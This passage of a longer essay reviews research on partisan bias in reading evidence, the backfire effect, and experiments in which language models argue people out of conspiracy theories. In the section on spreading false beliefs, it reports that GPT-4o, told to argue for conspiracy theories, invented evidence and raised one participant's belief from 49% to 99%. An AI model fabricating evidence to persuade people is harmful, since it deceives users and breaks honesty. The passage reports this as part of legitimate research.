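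At first, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals gave the right answer. In the control groups, extra time raised those shares by only three to five percentage points. *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, Sloane's account from the researchers' university, reports that in the networks that showed only the average answer, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals ended up right, which closed the gap between the two sides.

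The disagreement remained when party logos were on the screen. Centola said the improvements had "vanished completely", though the only change was a picture of an elephant and a donkey. This is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's complaint about the Nixon puzzle.

Guilbeault and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's own projection, and by this measure the logos made practically no difference to how much conservatives improved. On average, conservatives' forecasts improved by 0.57 million square kilometres in the networks without party cues, 0.56 million with the logos, and 0.57 million when people could see each other's ideology, compared with 0.33 million in the control group. The logos seem to have mattered mainly for whether a forecast switched between predicting more ice and predicting less. Liberals improved their forecasts more when they could see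 the others' ideology than when they saw only the average.

The researchers also ran the three kinds of network in three separate periods. Within each period, they randomly assigned people to a network or a control group, but they didn't randomly assign who saw logos. People recruited in different periods gave similar first answers, which is some reassurance that the groups were comparable.

A follow-up with 677 people avoided this problem. Everyone saw the same four answers, two from actual conservatives and two that the researchers had made up to represent liberals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all four answers either with political labels or without them. Conservatives improved significantly without the labels but not with them, while liberals improved either way. This supports the original finding, though directly comparing the two groups of conservatives would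 provide stronger evidence than showing that only one group improved significantly.

Even if the effect of the logos is real, its cause is unclear. A conservative who sees a donkey on the screen may become reluctant to agree with liberals, which would be identity protection. She may also suspect that partisans supplied the average and reasonably give it less weight. Guilbeault and colleagues say their results fit many psychological explanations and don't show which is correct. They also used only one graph and couldn't identify any lasting effect on people's beliefs about the climate.

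### Groups from a single party

If party loyalty distorts how people read facts, a single-party group should be the worst place to discuss them. Becker, Centola and the political scientist Ethan Porter tested this in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*.

In a series of experiments, researchers asked Democrats and Republicans questions with known numerical answers that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants saw answers only from members of their own party and could then revise what they had answered. One of the experiments had 560 people from each party, according to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of research on how opinions spread.

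GW School of Media and Public Affairs' *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that people's answers became 35% more accurate. They moved closer to the rest of their own party and also to the other party, whose answers they never saw.

The second result follows from the first if the parties start out wrong in opposite directions. When asked how many immigrants are in the country illegally, Democrats tend to guess too low and Republicans too high. If both groups become more accurate, they have to move towards each other.

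The gain in accuracy within one-sided groups is harder to explain. Suppose the true figure is 100 and four Republicans guess 100, 120, 140 and 160, which averages 130. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, it stays at 130. If the person who said 160 refuses to move while the others do, the average rises to about 134. The researchers expected a rise like this if loyalty made the most biased people the most stubborn. If the person who said 100 stands firm instead, the average falls to about 126. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the people who held their ground tended to be better informed.

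Two other experiments with like-minded groups had worse results. On Deliberation Day in Colorado, discussion pushed the liberal groups further left and the conservative groups further right. But those groups met face to face, tried to reach a joint decision, and discussed what the country should do rather than estimating a number that someone could look up.

The other experiment was part of the sea-ice study, in which Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five networks of liberals and five of conservatives. In the all-conservative networks, the share of people who were right rose from about 59% to 71%, compared with a final 88% among conservatives in mixed networks without party cues. The researchers concluded that conservatives hadn't learned significantly from one another, but with just five groups, the statistical test could hardly have reached significance even if every group had improved.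 The mixed networks clearly helped conservatives more, but the all-conservative networks may have helped too.

Participants in both studies also earned more for accurate answers. Becker stresses that they had a motive to be accurate, and says more research is needed to find out what happens when a group wants to stir up controversy instead. Earlier experiments showed that small payments can more than halve the gap between the parties' answers to factual questions. Caplan would expect this, since people who are paid for accuracy lose money by being wrong. People arguing about unemployment at a party meeting or online get no such payment and may win applause for exaggerating.

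But payment can't be the whole explanation, because people in the networks with party logos could earn just as much. They could earn at most $2.50 per answer, which is perhaps too little to outweigh party loyalty once people are reminded of it.

### 223 against 75, and 107 against 21

Kahan and colleagues designed their best-known experiment to test whether people misread political evidence because they are bad with numbers. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from a made-up study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version looked like this:

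| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities with no ban | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether cities with a ban were more likely to have a rise in crime or a fall than cities without one.

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (74.8%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (83.6%), so cities with a ban did better. Two shortcuts make the ban look harmful instead. One is to look only at the cities with a ban, where crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. The other is to compare the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with a ban and 107 without, which ignores that far more cities had a ban.

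Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look bad to anyone who worked out the proportions. Two other versions replaced the gun ban with a skin cream and crime with a rash. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using it.

Most people (59%) got the problem wrong, which is worse than guessing. In the skin cream version, people with higher numeracy did better whichever answer was right. In the gun ban version, they did much better only when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer suited their side than if it did not. For people with low numeracy, the difference was 25 points. The most numerate people were therefore the most polarized,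 though this 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points either way.

Their explanation is that people question the answer a shortcut gives them when they dislike it. Suppose a numerate liberal sees the table above. At first glance the ban appears to increase crime, which she doesn't want to believe, so she works out the proportions and finds the right answer. A numerate conservative likes the first impression and doesn't check it. When the headings are swapped, the conservative does the arithmetic and the liberal doesn't. People with low numeracy also have first impressions they dislike, but they are less able to find the error in them.

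If this were right, education would be less likely to bring people together, because learning statistics would make them better at defending what their side already thinks.

A philosophical critique, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), argues that the mechanism involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. A liberal's politics affect whether she starts the arithmetic, but if she does it, she does it correctly. The distinction matters for what could help, because someone who stops too early needs a reason to continue, whereas more thinking won't correct someone whose reasoning is biased towards her side.

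### Are numerate people really more polarized?

Other researchers soon tried to reproduce the result, and many couldn't. Kahan objected that some attempts were too small or included too few conservatives to count as replications. In emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate*, a researcher who had made an early attempt agreed that "replication" was the wrong word, while her co-author stood by their report. According to a reader's comment, their sample was 55 people, so Kahan's objection to its size was fair.

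In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered the objection with 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, twice as many as in the original study. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They kept the numbers in the table but used five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes.

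People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome, so numeracy didn't increase the political bias.

On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, bias was actually larger among less numerate people. Those with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, while the rest were only two points more accurate. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that numeracy reduces bias, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that numeracy makes bias worse.

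Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the original finding in Australia, six that had failed to reproduce it, and three that had got mixed results. Their own study should carry the most weight because it is larger and more representative than the original.

In a later study, *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave the gun and skin-cream problems to 1,000 adults recruited online. More numerate people were more biased towards what they had said beforehand about whether gun control reduces crime, but not towards their party's answer. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it, so it may not hold up either.

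Yu and Opfer's more useful finding is that people made fewer mistakes when the numbers were also drawn as lines. Each line represented one row of the table, and all the lines were the same length, with shading to show the proportion of cities where crime rose or fell. People could then compare two shaded lengths instead of 74.8% and 83.6%. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the tables, or roughly 64% of answers right instead of 36%. The lines helped just as much with guns as with skin cream, and with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. The gain of roughly 28 percentage points is far larger than the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues attribute to politics.

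### Wanting a conclusion or expecting it

None of this proves that loyalty causes the remaining bias. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime will expect a study to show it, and may stop checking once it seems to. She might do the same with a question her friends have never discussed.

In Kahan and colleagues' study, people were about 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun-ban table correctly when it showed the ban increasing crime, whatever their politics. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table about as much as politics did among those with low numeracy.

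The same problem affects Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on the death penalty. Its participants were Stanford students, 24 of them firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. After reading the two conflicting studies, they rated how well each had been done, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence that fits one's view more readily than equally good evidence that doesn't.

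The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got almost the same differences between the ratings.

But a study could still influence students who gave it a lower rating. After seeing only a study's result, without its methods or any criticism, both groups said their views had moved towards that result. For the study that favoured deterrence, supporters reported moving by 1.9 points and opponents by 0.7. Overall, the two groups reported moving further apart, and more so after reading the details and objections. However, these figures are the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. Guess and Coppock point out that no replication measuring people's views before and after has found the two sides moving apart. The original study also had no control group. In Guess and Coppock's own experiment, which randomly assigned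 the evidence people saw, both sides moved towards the evidence.

Different prior beliefs could explain the students' ratings, even if the students had no motive to protect their views. Each study surprised one of the two sides, and Kelly's argument that it is reasonable to check unwelcome results more closely applies to both. As with the examples of rational belief polarization, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the students had such a motive.

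Motives and expectations are especially hard to separate in politics because they nearly always favor the same conclusion. An environmentalist probably hopes that Arctic ice will survive, but she expects it to melt, and so do her friends. If she reads a graph as showing that it will melt, either her expectations or her loyalty to the group could explain her reading, but simple wishful thinking could not.

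Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political loyalty from that of prior beliefs by asking people what they already believed about each policy. People were six points more accurate when the right answer matched their prior belief. After adjusting for this, they were still 8.1 points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, only slightly less than the 9.3 points before the adjustment. This is the best evidence that something besides prior beliefs affects accuracy, but it isn't conclusive. Survey questions measure beliefs crudely, so some of the 8.1 points could come from prior beliefs that the questions missed.

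Participants had to say what the table showed, and a belief about gun control has no bearing on whether 74.8% is less than 83.6%. Someone who thinks a study is flawed can still read its numbers correctly and then reject its conclusion. A prior belief might explain why she doesn't check her first impression, but it doesn't make that impression correct.

### How much damage can a small bias do?

Replications have found that people tend to favour evidence that fits their views, both when they rate studies and when they read tables. The claim that the most numerate people are the most biased has failed to replicate. Some evidence supports the effect of party logos, but it comes from one graph, and the effect is weaker than the headlines suggested.

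A bias of 9.3 points seems small compared with the disagreement between the two groups of gun experts. If large groups of Democrats and Republicans read the same table, the shares who got it right would differ by only about nine points. People would still make most of the mistakes in these experiments if they ignored politics, because the table is confusing.

But small biases can add up. Suppose there are 20 equally good studies of a gun law, ten favourable and ten unfavourable, and people have to read each one from a table like Kahan's. With a bias of 9.3 points, a typical Democrat will conclude that about 11 studies support the law and a typical Republican that about nine do, however hard the tables are. If both start at 50% and treat every study as doubling or halving the odds, the Democrat will end up nearly 80% sure that the law works and the Republican just over 20% sure, a gap of almost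 60 points.

Most people never read 20 studies. They hear about studies from politicians and commentators, who may have misread them in the same way or may pass on only the ones they like.

If the Democrat and the Republican compared their answers, though, they could correct nearly all of these arithmetic mistakes. Either one could divide 223 by 298 and show the other what went wrong, much as one person can explain the card puzzle to a group. The conversation would work best if the tables had no party symbols on them. Both would also have to be willing to tell their friends that the other side had been right about some of the tables.

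## Can good evidence move committed believers, and does it favour the truth?

For several years after 2010, many journalists and researchers thought that correcting a political belief could strengthen it.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler made the idea well known in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 they gave 130 American students a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story also described an official report finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

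Among conservatives, 32% of those who hadn't seen the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, the correction worked as intended, with 22% agreeing without it and 13% agreeing after seeing it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a "backfire effect" and suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their view than they started with.

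Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the result depends on a few answers. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They showed more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 issues, including polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that backfired. An early draft had reported one exception, again about Iraq's weapons, according to Poynter (2016). Corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

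Nyhan has since changed his mind. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he says backfire is extremely rare and points out that he and Reifler had seen it in only two of their five experiments. But if corrections usually work, it is odd that false beliefs last so long. In 2015, for example, 42% of Americans still thought US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

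Part of Nyhan's answer is that the effects of corrections often fade, while politicians whom people trust keep repeating the false claim. After President Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

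People can also accept a fact without drawing the conclusion their opponents expect. For instance, a president's supporter might admit that unemployment has risen but blame Congress. The research on corrections therefore gives some support to the good-conditions version of the thesis, at least for simple facts, but almost none to the everyday version.

### Moving in the same direction

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws on a series of randomised experiments to argue that backfire is "rare to nonexistent". His main claim is that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount, whichever side they started on. In 20 earlier survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that these changes in opinion were small but mostly lasted at least ten days.

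This is reassuring for anyone who fears that evidence drives people apart, but it doesn't mean people will end up agreeing. If one group's average support for a policy is 70 out of 100 and another's is 30, a good argument that raises both by five points still leaves them 40 points apart.

With probabilities, the gap can grow at first. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that a gun law works and Bob thinks there is a 5% chance. They read a study, and both consider its result three times as likely if the law works than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, Alice goes to 75% and Bob to 14%, which widens the gap from 45 points to 61. After two more such studies they are at 96% and 59%, which is the first time they are closer than when they began. After several more they would nearly agree, because Alice can rise little further while Bob catches up.

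So shared evidence can close a gap even if neither side is more open-minded than the other, but it may take a lot of evidence pointing the same way. If favourable and unfavourable studies keep alternating, Alice's and Bob's views will keep rising and falling together without converging. In Coppock's experiments everyone in a group saw the same message, whereas people at home choose their own news, so two people who respond equally well to evidence can still move apart if they see different evidence.

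### Answering a believer's own reasons

Most of these experiments used short messages written for everybody. Someone who has spent years reading about the Kennedy assassination may have a dozen reasons for her view, and a general correction may not mention any of them. Few people have the knowledge to answer all twelve on the spot, but an AI model may be able to.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then chatted for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it by addressing that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. Among those who had named fraud in the 2020 presidential election, belief fell by 10.6 points more on a 100-point scale than among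 people who had chatted about something else.

That effect was surprisingly large, perhaps because people deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed a polite listener, or gave in to the length of its answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reported two experiments with 2,193 people that removed these possible causes one at a time. The table shows the main results of the first.

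| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model uses no facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model's replies still called the theory false but relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as requests to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. These replies contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

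The other features may still matter somewhat. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. Telling the model to avoid facts also removed its references to sources and experts, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing each.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. Other participants got a single message that answered their reasons for the belief, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from having their reasons answered rather than from the back-and-forth.

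A list of facts that doesn't address a person's own reasons changes belief much less than a conversation that does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, a conversation with a large language model lowered their belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. A list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. Hardly anything was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the model more often pointed out how little anyone knew. That adds no facts about the gunman, but it can be a good reason to doubt a detailed plot.

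Unlike Coppock's parallel movement, these changes bring believers closer to everyone else, because someone who is 80% sure the moon landings were faked has more room to move towards the truth than someone who already thinks they were real. But in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, only 23% of those who had leaned towards thinking their theory true leaned the other way after the standard conversation, and average belief was still 66%.

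### When friends share the belief

Costello and colleagues tested a version of the idea that facts do little to change beliefs people hold to keep their place in a group. In their second experiment, they asked participants how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. They found no clear sign that the conversation worked less well when more of these people agreed. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, it lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat.

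But across all participants the difference was about 13 points, so the effect in this quarter was little more than half as large. This smaller effect could be due to chance. The results are compatible with friends' agreement either making no difference to the effect or cancelling most of it.

The test also puts little social pressure on believers, who talk to a machine in private and can concede a point without anyone they know finding out. A woman who depends on her conservative neighbours for business, as in Kahan's example, would face the social consequences only later, when the subject came up in her shop. The 2024 results suggest that changed beliefs can last through two months of ordinary life, though Costello and colleagues didn't measure whether people told their friends.

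### Republicans and the 2020 election

Belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is a harder test than belief in a faked moon landing, because it is tied to a party and its leader. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Shaye-Ann Hopkins, Thomas Costello and colleagues report two experiments, conducted before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud.

In the first, some participants discussed their claims with a model that responded with evidence, and others with a model that simply told them they were wrong. Afterwards, confidence that fraud had changed the result was about 64 out of 100 in the evidence group and about 68 in the comparison group, a difference of 3.7 points. Also tailoring the arguments to people's values made no significant difference. People with the strongest beliefs moved the most, the opposite of what the backfire effect would predict.

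The second experiment used a chat about cats and dogs for comparison. Evidence made people 4.4 points less sure of the specific claim they had described, while a message without facts did not change how sure they were. But one analysis found that the evidence and the message without facts each lowered belief in the broader claim that fraud changed the result by about three points. The evidence may have led people to give up a particular argument, and something else may have softened their overall view.

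These effects are well below the 10.6 points in the 2024 study. One possible reason is that many participants were probably hearing the claim from politicians they supported as another election approached. The first experiment also used a tougher comparison, because the other model was meant to change people's minds too.

Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found that the median participant was exactly as confident after talking to ChatGPT as before. But only 15 people discussed the election (the other ten talked about music), so the study could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

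### Can the same method spread false beliefs?

If facts and arguments change people's minds, true claims might have an advantage, since there should be better evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A model argued for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

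In an experiment with 814 people, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o was free to make things up. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The gap between the sizes of those two effects could easily be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it.

One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After a conversation full of invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. The model then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

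In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 10.98 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.55. Sometimes the model began listing accurate facts in favour of a theory and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

If the effects were additive, someone who heard both sides would end up about one point more sceptical when the model could lie, and more than six points more sceptical when it had to be accurate. The truth has better evidence behind it, but people can't easily tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation, so their willingness to change their minds helps whoever is talking to them.

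An accurate argument can still mislead, as the remaining 4.55 points show. A speaker can choose true facts that suggest something false, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find nothing to correct. For example, governments have carried out secret experiments on their citizens, but that doesn't show that one is now spraying them from planes.

Some evidence suggests that the truth does better over a longer exchange. In the first of these two experiments, the corrections more than undid the false arguments, leaving people on average 3.2 points less convinced than when they started. But the corrections came last. Nobody tested the reverse order, with a skilled liar replying to accurate arguments, so we don't know whether the good arguments would be undone just as easily.

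The truth also did better when people imagined speaking publicly. In a further experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the model argued against it. When the model argued for it, the share rose by at most nine points, and it fell sharply with one model that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. People seem to be more careful about what they would tell others than about what they privately believe. If so, false beliefs may spread less readily than the changes in private belief suggest, though the participants never posted anything.

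### When the source seems to be on the other side

Most participants in the earlier experiments probably had no strong view of the model's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, examined how such a view affects persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether rent control works or tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such question with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view.

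Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A general message about bias that didn't mention a party reduced persuasion less than the partisan warnings did, so the partisan warnings apparently worked by suggesting that the model was on the other side.

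People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. It could also be sensible caution about a source that may be slanted, and the warning's effect was no stronger among people who especially disliked the other side. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Still, nearly three quarters of the effect remained. A single screen of text is a much weaker attack on a source, though, than years of hearing from trusted politicians that it is corrupt. Sapienza and Zingales had found that telling people what economists think barely changed their answers. ChatGPT gave people the economists' reasons and could respond to their objections, and this moved even many who suspected it of bias. The questions weren't all the same in the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who doubt experts'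 conclusions may still listen to their arguments.

### Do people get better at judging the next claim?

The evidence is mixed on whether talking people out of one conspiracy theory makes them less inclined to believe later ones. The month after the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 872 of its participants about a more recent attack on a church in Michigan. Those who had discussed the Kirk theories with a model were no less inclined than the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new attack. A similar follow-up to the Trump experiment had found some benefit.

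In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people learn to judge claims for themselves. Over a month, 67 participants tried to tell real news items from fake ones, each a headline with a picture. They discussed some items with an AI model and judged new ones alone. The model's help improved their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start.

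Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the model instead of learning from it. That is plausible, because the model gave them the answer and reasons for it, so they had little need to work anything out. But everyone in the study used the model, so some of the decline could have come from boredom or harder items. Participants also judged only a few new items at a time. A better test would give half the participants the same practice without the model. Some of the other half could perhaps get questions from the model before seeing its answer.
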